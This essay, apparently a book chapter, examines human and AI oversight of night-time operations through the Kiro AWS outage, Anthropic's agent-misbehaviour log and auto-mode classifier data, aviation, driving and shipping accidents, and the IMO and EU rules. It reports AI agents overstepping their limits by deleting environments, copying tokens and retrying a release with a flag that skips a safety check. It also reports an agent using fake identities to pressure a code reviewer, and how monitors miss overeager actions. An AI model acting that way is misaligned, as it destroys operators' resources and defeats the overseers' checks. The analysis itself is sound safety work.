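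In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times investigation based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make some changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) adds that the outage affected one service in parts of mainland China.

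Amazon rejected this explanation. It blamed user error, a role with the wrong access settings, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the event as extremely limited. It said the event affected only a service that customers use to track their costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second incident entirely false.

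The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment and the newspaper's sources explain why it did so. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same deletion. But Amazon did not say what Kiro had been asked to do or whether it chose to delete anything, so its statement doesn't show that Kiro's judgement was sound. If the engineers had asked for a small change, Kiro overreached by deleting the whole environment, even though the system allowed it.

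Since then, Amazon has required a second person to review access to live systems. Google goes further and bars its agents from using their developers' standing credentials. Each agent has a separate identity and gets access only when it needs it. Practice at Anthropic is looser in at least one case. The engineer who built the on-call setup also has an agent that gradually releases new features using his own permissions.

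### Why agents exceed their authority

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. The company reports that one agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, another copied an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. These examples come from the agents' own developer, which doesn't report how often such incidents happen, but they are useful because they show ordinary work going wrong without an attacker.

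Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an AI agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, pursuing what the user wants by means the user wouldn't approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as its own. It may follow hostile instructions that somebody has hidden in a file or web page it reads. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

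Overeager actions are hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. In one example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. In another, a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. An on-call engineer in a hurry might do the same, but would know they were overriding a safeguard and could expect a colleague to ask why.

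### How approval becomes routine

Requiring a person to approve each action should prevent this kind of overreach, if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests; an earlier figure was 93%. Neither figure by itself shows that users are careless, since a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

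A better test is to insert a dangerous request and see who rejects it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

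Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it let through. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16.

| Who reviews the 1,053 dangerous commands | Commands let through |
|---|---|
| The testers alone | 910 |
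| The classifier alone | 116 |
| Both, if either can block | 110 |

The last figure, which follows from Anthropic's counts, suggests that an inattentive person adds almost nothing to a fairly good automatic check. The testers had none of their own work at risk, though, and people may read more carefully when they do. Anthropic also sells the product that the study favours. It didn't report the time of day, so the study can't show how an engineer would respond to a single request at 3 a.m. That engineer wouldn't have clicked through 50 other requests first, but even the early-session figure of 17% is low.

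Many users go on to remove the permission requests altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that automatically allowed some commands, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. The agent's role grows by custom as users, each trying to save a few clicks, give it authority that few of them would have granted if asked directly.

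People seem to pay more attention to bigger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may reject many plans out of preference and not because the plans are dangerous, but they are probably reading them. Similarly, Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google expect reviewers who check every line of code to tire and start rubber-stamping as agents write more, and want them to review designs and policies instead. An on-call team could apply this by agreeing during the day which repairs the agent may make at night.

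An agent can also put pressure on the person who approves its work. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent created fake online identities to try to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The attempt failed. Tony Garcia, the security chief interviewed in the article, says that in a large organisation an unfamiliar name may be enough to get something approved, so a company also has to verify that its approvers are human.

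### When one machine approves another

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. This is delegation rather than overreach, because the company announced the change and users can reverse it. Some customers use the mode at night. Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight, and people review the finished work in the morning.

Automatic approval has the same trade-off as any other monitor. Anthropic's classifier first makes a quick, cautious decision, then reasons at more length about anything it has flagged. The table shows how the classifier performed when Anthropic described the design, before later improvements. The harmless actions came from 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, and the overeager ones from 52 real cases.

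| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With the longer reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The longer reasoning cut needless interruptions from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, but it also let through more than twice as many overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code, the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history.

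The agent and its reviewer may also share blind spots. Anthropic's classifier ran on a Claude model and checked Claude's work. It saw the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't talk it into a bad decision. Both models could still misread an instruction in the same way.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure the problem. It compares how often a reviewer misses the builder's own errors with how often it misses errors from an independent source:

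ρ = miss rate on the builder's own errors / miss rate on independent errors

The two fail independently if ρ is 1 and tend to fail together if it is higher. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of its agents' real overeager actions and 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data, a ratio of about 3. Overeager actions and data leaks are different kinds of error, so this ratio isn't a fair estimate of ρ, but it shows why a fair one would be useful. Garcia is building reviewers that use different models from the agents they check. Ghanem expects ordinary test programs and mathematical proofs to help as well, for the errors they cover.

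Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves instead of relying on auto mode. Its engineers wrote that the mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully.

### Überlingen: a controller and a cockpit device disagree

All this assumes that a person who is paying attention should have the last word. The strongest evidence against that rule comes from the collision of a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane over Überlingen, in southern Germany, at about 23:35 local time on 1 July 2002. All 71 people on board the two planes died. The German investigation bureau, the BFU, published its findings in 2004.

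Both aircraft carried a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is conventional automation, not AI. It tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. If a collision seems likely within seconds, the two devices coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

One controller in Zurich was handling the whole area from two workstations. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years when night traffic was light. Technicians were working on the radar system, so the visual warning of approaching conflicts was unavailable. The main telephone system was also out of service, and the back-up line was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and called repeatedly, but couldn't get through. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed flight to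 another airport and noticed the conflict late.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide |

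The Boeing crew descended in response to their device's instruction. The Tupolev crew also descended, following the controller's instruction, although the co-pilot pointed out that their device's instruction was to climb. The controller didn't know what instructions the devices had issued. The Boeing crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller didn't take in the message.

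The device's orders would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed them, but the controller's order could also have worked if both had ignored the device. Both aircraft had been at 36,000 feet, and they collided at about 34,900. If the Boeing had stayed level, the descending Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it. They collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew obeyed the device.

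The BFU found that international and national instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as a more important protection than TCAS. Two Japanese airliners had already nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller's order instead of the TCAS instruction. About 100 people were injured in the sudden manoeuvre.

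### The priority rule

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS order to climb or descend even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the order. They must also tell the controller, who then has to stop giving instructions that would change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over.

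The rule gives the machine priority over the controller for less than a minute, and only for avoiding another aircraft. Pilots can still refuse an order that would fly them into a mountain or cause a stall, and the controller takes over again afterwards.

In some encounters where one crew flew the wrong way, the version of the device in use in 2002 could also fail to reverse its orders in time. Engineers corrected this in a later version. Giving a machine priority makes its remaining faults matter more, because the people who might have overruled it have been told not to.

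### What justifies machine authority

TCAS can reasonably overrule a controller because it is fast and its task is narrow. Over Überlingen, it had 36 seconds to separate the aircraft, too little time for a controller to notice the conflict, work out a solution and explain it to two crews. It chooses among only a few vertical manoeuvres, so engineers can test it on very large numbers of simulated encounters. Since 2003, pilots and controllers everywhere have also had the same rule about which instruction to follow.

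An on-call agent seldom has such a strong case for acting without approval. Most outages do more damage with every minute but don't become irreversible within seconds. Under the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, the agent should wait for approval if a reviewer would prevent, on average, more loss than the delay would cause.

Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute and a woken engineer takes 20 minutes to decide whether to approve the agent's proposed repair, so the delay costs $20,000. The repair has a 1% chance of destroying data worth $5 million, an expected loss of $50,000. An engineer who would notice 90% of such errors saves $45,000 on average, so the agent should wait. An engineer who would notice only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, saves $6,800 on average, which is less than the delay costs.

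That result is a reason to change the setup, because the expected loss from letting the agent act is still $50,000. If a separate backup limited the possible damage to $100,000, even the careful engineer would save only $900 by checking, and the agent could reasonably act alone. Replit's improvements to its rollback system work this way.

Ghanem proposes five criteria for letting machines act alone in security work: how serious the consequences are, whether people can reverse them, how urgent the action is, whether anyone can verify the result, and whether an attacker could exploit the system. Disconnecting one laptop that is spreading malware meets most of them, because it is urgent and easy to reverse, and a false alarm does little harm. Disconnecting a hospital's patient-record system on the same evidence would not meet most of them, because a false alarm could endanger patients and an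 attacker might want that outcome.

Even after 300 repairs without a serious error, an agent could still have a true error rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. That is the rate in the example above, where acting alone risked $50,000 each time. Google lets its agents act alone only on specific kinds of incident, after sustained success measured against answers that human experts have verified. Judging each kind of incident separately is more informative than using an overall success rate, because a thousand good restarts are little evidence that an agent can safely repair a database.

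A night team also needs its own version of the priority rule. An engineer who wakes up during an outage might add servers while the agent is taking them out of service, and each could undo the other's work. Google's control system checks for conflicting actions before it carries one out, but it can detect only those that go through it. Under a simple rule, the agent would stop making changes as soon as an engineer takes over the incident and resume only when the engineer hands it back. The team should name in advance the few automatic actions that have to continue, such as cutting power to an overheating machine, and tell everyone on the rota not to override them.

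## Who answers for what happens on the watch

If an AI agent wipes a database at 3 a.m., its company will ask who was responsible. That question can have several meanings, and the answer may be different for each.

| Meaning | Question | Likely answer for the database |
|---|---|---|
| Operational responsibility | Who had to keep the system safe that night? | The engineer on call |
| Legal liability | Who has to pay or face punishment? | Perhaps the company or the agent's maker, depending on contracts and the law |
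| Blame | Whom do people hold at fault? | Often whoever approved the command |
| Traceability | Can anyone reconstruct what happened? | Only if the logs show the command, the approval and what the engineer could see |

Accident investigators deliberately leave liability to others. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) explains that, under British rules, the sole aim of a marine safety investigation is to prevent future accidents. Courts generally can't use such reports to decide who is liable. MAIB (2025) placed a similar restriction on its interim report about the container ship Solong, whose master later stood trial. People may say more about their mistakes to an investigator who isn't preparing a case against them.

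### What accountability can mean for a machine

A court can imprison a ship's officer or fine a company, but it can't usefully punish software. Accountability for a machine has to come from recording what it did, auditing the records, withdrawing its authority after a failure, and placing duties on the people who make and run it.

The records have to come from the system itself and not, as with Replit's agent, from the machine's later account of its behaviour. A useful log would contain the data the machine received, its software version, each alert and action, and the name of whoever responded. This log is harder to falsify than the observation sheets on the Essex wards, but it can still mislead if "resolved" means only that someone pressed a button.

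Taking authority away from a machine also differs from taking a certificate away from an officer. One officer's failure to see an unlit boat is little evidence about other officers, but if a camera lookout misses the boat, every ship with the same software might miss it too, so all their owners may have to stop relying on it at once. The threat of losing authority won't make the machine more careful. Any deterrent has to act on the maker, through lost sales or damages, or on the shipowner, who has to put a person back on watch.

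### The IMO code for autonomous ships

Many of these duties now appear in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which has applied on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships with functions that run autonomously or under remote control, if the ship's flag state decides that existing rules are impracticable or insufficient for them. Extra automation alone doesn't bring a ship under the code, so it might not apply to a ship whose AI camera only reports to an officer on watch. It would probably apply to a ship that leaves its bridge empty with a machine in charge.

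The code's main provisions on responsibility are these:

- A human master is responsible for the ship at all times and must have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.
- The master may work from a control centre ashore, unless there are people on board, in which case the master should be on board too.
- A written summary allocates tasks between people and machines in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. It should allow the authorities to judge how heavy the human workload will be.
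- Crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control.
- An override of the navigation system should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and immediate.
- The ship or its operator should keep electronic records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the operation, including automated decisions.

The written allocation can be quite detailed. The code defines an "agent" as a person or software that performs or supervises control actions, and divides those actions into the same four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000. A shipowner could therefore assign the search for boats to the camera, leave the decision to turn with the officer, and name the person who supervises the camera. The code also bars using software beyond what the approved plan of operations provides for,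 so habitually relying on it for more would breach the plan.

Requiring an independent override is sensible, because a stop button that relies on the autopilot's software would fail if that software froze, much as the Royal Majesty's position alarm failed along with its GPS.

Machines can also lose their authority under the code. A ship's certificate lapses if the required surveys don't take place, and a software update that may affect the system's stability or security calls for an additional survey. The companies that develop, deploy or operate the software should make it auditable and traceable to them, but none of these rules determines who pays after a collision.

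Thirty days of records is enough to investigate a collision, which people notice immediately, but it is less useful for finding rare misses. If a monitor misses one event per 1,000 nights on average, a 30-night record has only about a 3% chance of containing a miss. To measure how well the monitor works, auditors would need records from many ships or a much longer period, and an independent way to tell when it had missed something.

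### How much time is ample?

The code doesn't specify how many minutes count as "ample time", but it states that people responsible for the ship should always be "able and prepared to take over" without risk to the outcome. Studies of woken pilots suggest that an officer asleep in a cabin would have trouble meeting that standard. ABB's proposal for an unattended bridge would meet it only with a much longer warning or a loose interpretation of "prepared".

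The rule on the master's location creates a similar difficulty. The master of a crewed cargo ship has to be on board, but is usually in bed at 3 a.m. If the officer were asleep as well, the master would still be responsible under the code, but would know nothing about an approaching vessel until an alarm went off. On conventional ships the master is also responsible while asleep, but an officer is awake to deal with the first few minutes.

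The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records that the committee postponed a proposal by Saudi Arabia to cover interaction between people and automation, and saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating the master's duties. These are arguably the two most important subjects for a night watch. Governments are to gather experience with the voluntary code first, and the committee asked for proposals on how to do so for its December 2026 session.

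According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version should follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

### Named as responsible, but unable to act

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues from a late draft that the code contradicts itself because it defines autonomous processes as ones that work without human intervention, yet requires human oversight of them. I don't think the contradiction is as serious as it looks, since a thermostat runs without intervention and someone can still turn it off. A more practical worry is that a person who hasn't had to intervene for months may not know when to.

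Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, uses the term "capability gap" for cases where the rules name someone as responsible who lacks the information, time, authority or means to do the job. A remote master might see a picture that arrives several seconds late, or have to deal with alarms from three ships at once, and still be formally responsible.

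Leite Neves da Luz looks for the gap in four places. The master needs information good enough to judge whether the machine is right, though not an account of every step in its calculations. The master also needs time to use that information. It must be clear who gives orders to whom. Investigators need records that show whether intervention was realistically possible.

A log might show that a system raised an alert at 03:10 and that nobody responded. An investigator would also need to know whether the alert reached the right cabin, how loud it was and how many false alarms came before it to tell whether the officer ignored it or never had a chance to respond.

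Leite Neves da Luz wants the IMO's trial period to test these points directly, with failed connections, competing alerts and attempted overrides under time pressure. Such tests would be more informative than counting accident-free voyages, for the same reason that thirty ships couldn't settle the 1990s argument about lone watchkeepers.

### Tempe: a test car and its safety driver

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, using software that classified what its sensors detected, so the crash resembles a watch shared with an AI monitor more closely than the ship accidents do. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take over if necessary.

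The NTSB published its investigation in 2019. The car's data allowed it to reconstruct the last few seconds in detail.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It determines that a collision is imminent, then holds back from braking for one second |
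| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts to slow the car |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The system detected her in plenty of time but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the driver to deal with emergencies. But the software didn't alert the driver until the delay was over.

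The alert came 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for the driver to react. To have a real chance of avoiding the crash or reducing its severity, the driver had to be watching the road already. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 60 metres to stop, a distance the car covered in about three seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

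Vasquez had repeatedly looked down, and the NTSB found she was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers later said the show was only playing in the background and she was looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The investigators also criticized Uber. In the autumn of 2017 the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera filmed the driver, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings. Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was in control. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's lack of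 oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

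### Solong: a lone watchkeeper in daylight

On the morning of 10 March 2025, the Solong was travelling at about 16 knots when it hit the Stena Immaculate, a tanker anchored off the Humber in eastern England. The tanker was carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel, and the collision caused an explosion and fire. Mark Pernia, a seaman at the bow of the Solong, died. The Solong had conventional equipment such as an autopilot and radar, but no AI system on watch.

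The master, Vladimir Motin, had been the only watchkeeper since 7 a.m. The Maritime Executive, citing MAIB's interim findings, reports that neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge and that visibility in the area varied between a quarter of a mile and two miles. Motin had captained the ship for 15 years, according to the Crown Prosecution Service.

In February 2026 a jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. In the sentencing remarks, *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026) called him "a serious accident waiting to happen" because he routinely sailed without the bridge watch alarm, knowing that this broke international rules.

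But the judge made no finding that the alarm would have prevented the collision, and that caution seems right. Motin was on the bridge, and the chief engineer and the cook had spent 20 to 30 minutes there with him. He might have reset the alarm several times without looking ahead, or he might have glanced up while resetting it and seen the tanker.

Motin claimed that he had seen the tanker, tried to turn at about one mile, and believed the steering had failed. In a separate ruling, the judge, Baker, rejected this as highly implausible and thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout from about 10:00 by the ship's clock until the collision at 10:47. The radar had picked up the tanker about 37 minutes before impact, so here too a machine had detected the danger and the person responsible had not registered it.

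The rejected story would have brought Motin a longer sentence, because the judge considered it worse to see a tanker ahead and sail into it without sounding the alarm than to fail to notice it. He was grossly negligent on either version, and sounding the general alarm would "surely have saved" Pernia.

The case also shows a limit of traceability. The court had sound from both ships' data recorders and video of the collision from other cameras, but it still had to infer what Motin was paying attention to. It relied on his inaction for a minute after the impact, what he told the chief engineer and messages from his wife. In Tempe, a camera pointing at the driver gave much more direct evidence. Many officers would object to being filmed throughout a watch, for some of the same reasons that patients object to cameras in their bedrooms. Without similar evidence, though, a log can show when the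 radar detected a ship but not whether anyone looked at the screen.

### Does the nearest person take the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the human operator closest to an accident, even one with little control over the automated system that failed. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

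Her two main examples both happened at night and involved conventional automation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control room indicator suggested it had closed. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. Public accounts of both accidents focused on the operators' errors. These cases illustrate how blame moves towards the operator, but two are too few to establish how often this happens.

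One could reply that watchkeepers have real duties. Watching the road was almost all of Vasquez's job, and the person she was supposed to protect died. Appointing a watchkeeper would achieve little if nobody could ever blame them for failing to watch. The table compares what Vasquez and Motin could have done.

| | Uber's safety driver | Solong's master |
|---|---|---|
| First detection by the machine | 5.6 seconds before impact | About 37 minutes before impact |
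| Means of avoiding the collision | Brakes and steering wheel | Engine and rudder |
| Control over other safeguards | Little: the company had removed the second person and disabled Volvo's braking | Considerable: he could have switched on the watch alarm and posted a lookout |
| Criminal outcome | Three years' supervised probation for endangerment | Six years in prison for manslaughter |

Elish's argument explains little about the Solong collision. Motin had the authority, the equipment and the time to act, and he had not lost any decisions to an unfamiliar machine. The person nearest to the collision was also the one who could most easily have prevented it.

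Tempe is a harder case. Vasquez could have braked, so she was more than a scapegoat. But Uber had given one person a job that research on vigilance had long suggested people do badly, in a car that usually drove well, with supervisors who rarely checked. It was predictable that some driver would stop watching, though not which one. I think both she and the company were at fault, and the fault of one doesn't reduce the fault of the other. Only Vasquez was convicted, however, and her conviction did not restore the second person or the emergency braking to the next car.

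### The "Don't blame me" experiment

An AI monitor may make watchkeepers feel less responsible than they are. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Participants watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, for example because a camera broke. A sound signalled that they had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and they had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions or reject them all.

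A simulated AI aid greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. A correct action was always available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure. They then rated their own and others' responsibility on scales from 1 to 7.

People with only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups didn't differ significantly from each other. The one-action group also felt they had less influence on the crash and knew less about the situation. The effect on responsibility was large: based on the reported test statistics, the number of options accounted for roughly 35% of the variation in people's ranked ratings of their own responsibility.

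The responsibility they gave up didn't clearly go to anyone else. Ratings of the AI developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. The paper's summary reports no change for the AI either, but the detailed results show a small difference between the groups with one and six options, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. It would be worrying if, outside the laboratory, a ship's officer felt less responsible and nobody else felt more so.

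People left with only one option decided correctly more often, and faster, than everyone else. But cutting the options from six to four or two made no significant difference to accuracy. A designer who wanted better decisions would therefore have to remove the choice altogether, which is also when people felt less responsible.

Participants could still reject the single action, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Rejecting it wouldn't have saved the drone, so Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. An engineer woken to approve one proposed repair is in a similar position if they have no time to investigate or suggest another. The engineer might have a real choice if rejecting the repair made the agent stop safely, or if a colleague could take over.

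The experiment measured only how responsible participants felt, not their actual responsibility. They were mostly beginners in a simulation where nobody could get hurt, and they answered after a crash they could not have prevented. The experiment didn't test whether people who feel less responsible also watch less carefully, as Skitka's correlations suggested they might. That question matters more for a night watch.

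### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns some of this into legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should stay aware of.

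Awareness alone may not help much, since nearly half the Berlin students who encountered the aid's error during the day followed it despite a warning. Article 26 is more useful because it puts duties on the organisation that uses the system. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, compared with the IMO's 30 days, and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed poses a serious enough risk.

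Faas and colleagues think that letting a person only approve or ignore a machine's recommendation might appear to satisfy the Act, but they argue that such a pseudo-choice shouldn't count. Their argument fits the wording about override and authority, though regulators and courts will have to decide how much time and information a real choice needs.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as safety components of critical digital infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, including many medical devices. An agent that restarts the servers of an ordinary online shop would probably not be high-risk.

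Much watchkeeping at sea and in the air also falls outside these articles, because marine equipment, aircraft and road vehicles come under separate EU laws. The Act's oversight requirements apply to them only when the EU writes similar rules into those laws. For now, a hospital in the EU that buys an AI monitor can expect binding oversight duties in 2028, while a shipowner who buys an AI lookout has a voluntary code and the existing watchkeeping rules.

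## Practices that keep people and machines to their duties

Laws and codes can require oversight, but the people who run a watch still have to decide what to do each night. The best evidence on what works comes from airports and laboratories rather than night watches.

The Optus outage of September 2025 shows several of the problems at once. Shortly after midnight on 18 September, engineers took a gateway on the Australian phone company's network out of service for a firewall upgrade. Ordinary calls went through by another route, but most emergency calls that depended on the gateway failed, and the fault lasted almost 14 hours. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* reports that only 150 of 605 attempted emergency calls connected. Two people died, according to *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025). The regulator has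 since taken Optus to court (SBS News, *ACMA sues Optus over 2025 network outage and failed Triple Zero calls*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions an AI monitor, so the case is best treated as a failure of conventional monitoring.

### Written duties and call criteria

When several people and machines share a watch, each person may assume that someone else has noticed a problem. A written division of duties assigns each duty to one holder, and call criteria define when that holder should wake somebody.

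Between 10:13 a.m. and 2:11 p.m., five customers told Optus's call centre that they couldn't reach the emergency number. The operators escalated none of these reports because their script focused too narrowly on immediate danger. Optus tested emergency calls only after an ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m., and ordered the gateway's restoration 49 minutes later. If the first customer's report had led to the same response, the outage might have ended more than three hours earlier. Testing after every customer report would have required about five calls in four hours.

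Call criteria therefore have to cover more than the readings designers expect. The bridge rules already require a call when a landmark fails to appear on time. The criteria for an AI monitor could include missing data or a report from outside the watch that contradicts the screen.

Written instructions can also spread a mistake. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), engineers at Optus's contractor, Nokia, chose a 2022 procedure that left out the step to divert traffic. Three reviewers missed the omission, and an engineer then followed the procedure exactly. Length is a problem too. Kerry Schott, who led an independent review for Optus, found a crisis manual of more than 40 pages and doubted that anyone would read it in a crisis.

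### Spoken handovers

A relief can take over a watch without learning what is unusual about it. In a spoken handover, the outgoing watchkeeper describes the situation and the relief repeats it back, so they can catch any misunderstanding. If an AI monitor shares the watch, they also need to cover which sensors are down, which alerts someone has muted, and what the machine has done on its own.

Nokia told Optus that the upgrade would go ahead that night, received no response and started anyway. If someone at Optus had needed to repeat the plan aloud before it began, they might have asked where the emergency calls would go.

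The argument for spoken handovers here rests on seafaring rules and accidents, which can't show how much harm handovers prevent. But a handover takes little time, perhaps ten minutes for two people.

### Tasks that make the watchkeeper look

The driving and Berlin studies suggested that having something to do helps tired people stay alert. But the wrong task can make them monitor less carefully, since the participants in Parasuraman's experiment became complacent only when they had other work to do. Paperwork might keep a nurse awake but make them less likely to notice what the monitor has missed.

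A better task makes the watchkeeper check what the machine is monitoring. A ship's officer could take a bearing on a lighthouse every 20 minutes and compare it with the electronic chart. A nurse could count a patient's breaths and write down the number before looking at the monitor. Resetting the bridge watch alarm isn't such a check, because an officer can do it without looking outside.

Staff can also swap tasks. *Science Security* (2018), CASRA's newsletter about security screening, cites a study in which busy airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes. At one European airport, screeners change position about every 20 minutes. A ship with one officer on the bridge can't rotate tasks this way without paying for a second person.

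### Training that includes the machine's failures

Telling people that a machine can fail has less effect than letting them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed results from 23 engineering students who used the simulated life-support system described earlier. All of them were told that its automated aid, which was not AI, might fail. For about half, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had overlooked.

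In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. It missed another three faults later.

| Training | Overlooked the first miss | Overlooked the second miss |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 80% | 22% |
| Warning and two experienced misses | 18% | 18% |

The groups were small, but the difference at the first miss was large. Students who had only received a warning caught up by the second miss, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first, but on a real watch the first miss could kill somebody.

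The training made almost no difference to whether students followed a wrong diagnosis the aid gave later. Across the groups, 74% did. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people trained with wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully but didn't look around more while it was silent. A night team therefore needs practice with both missed events and wrong advice.

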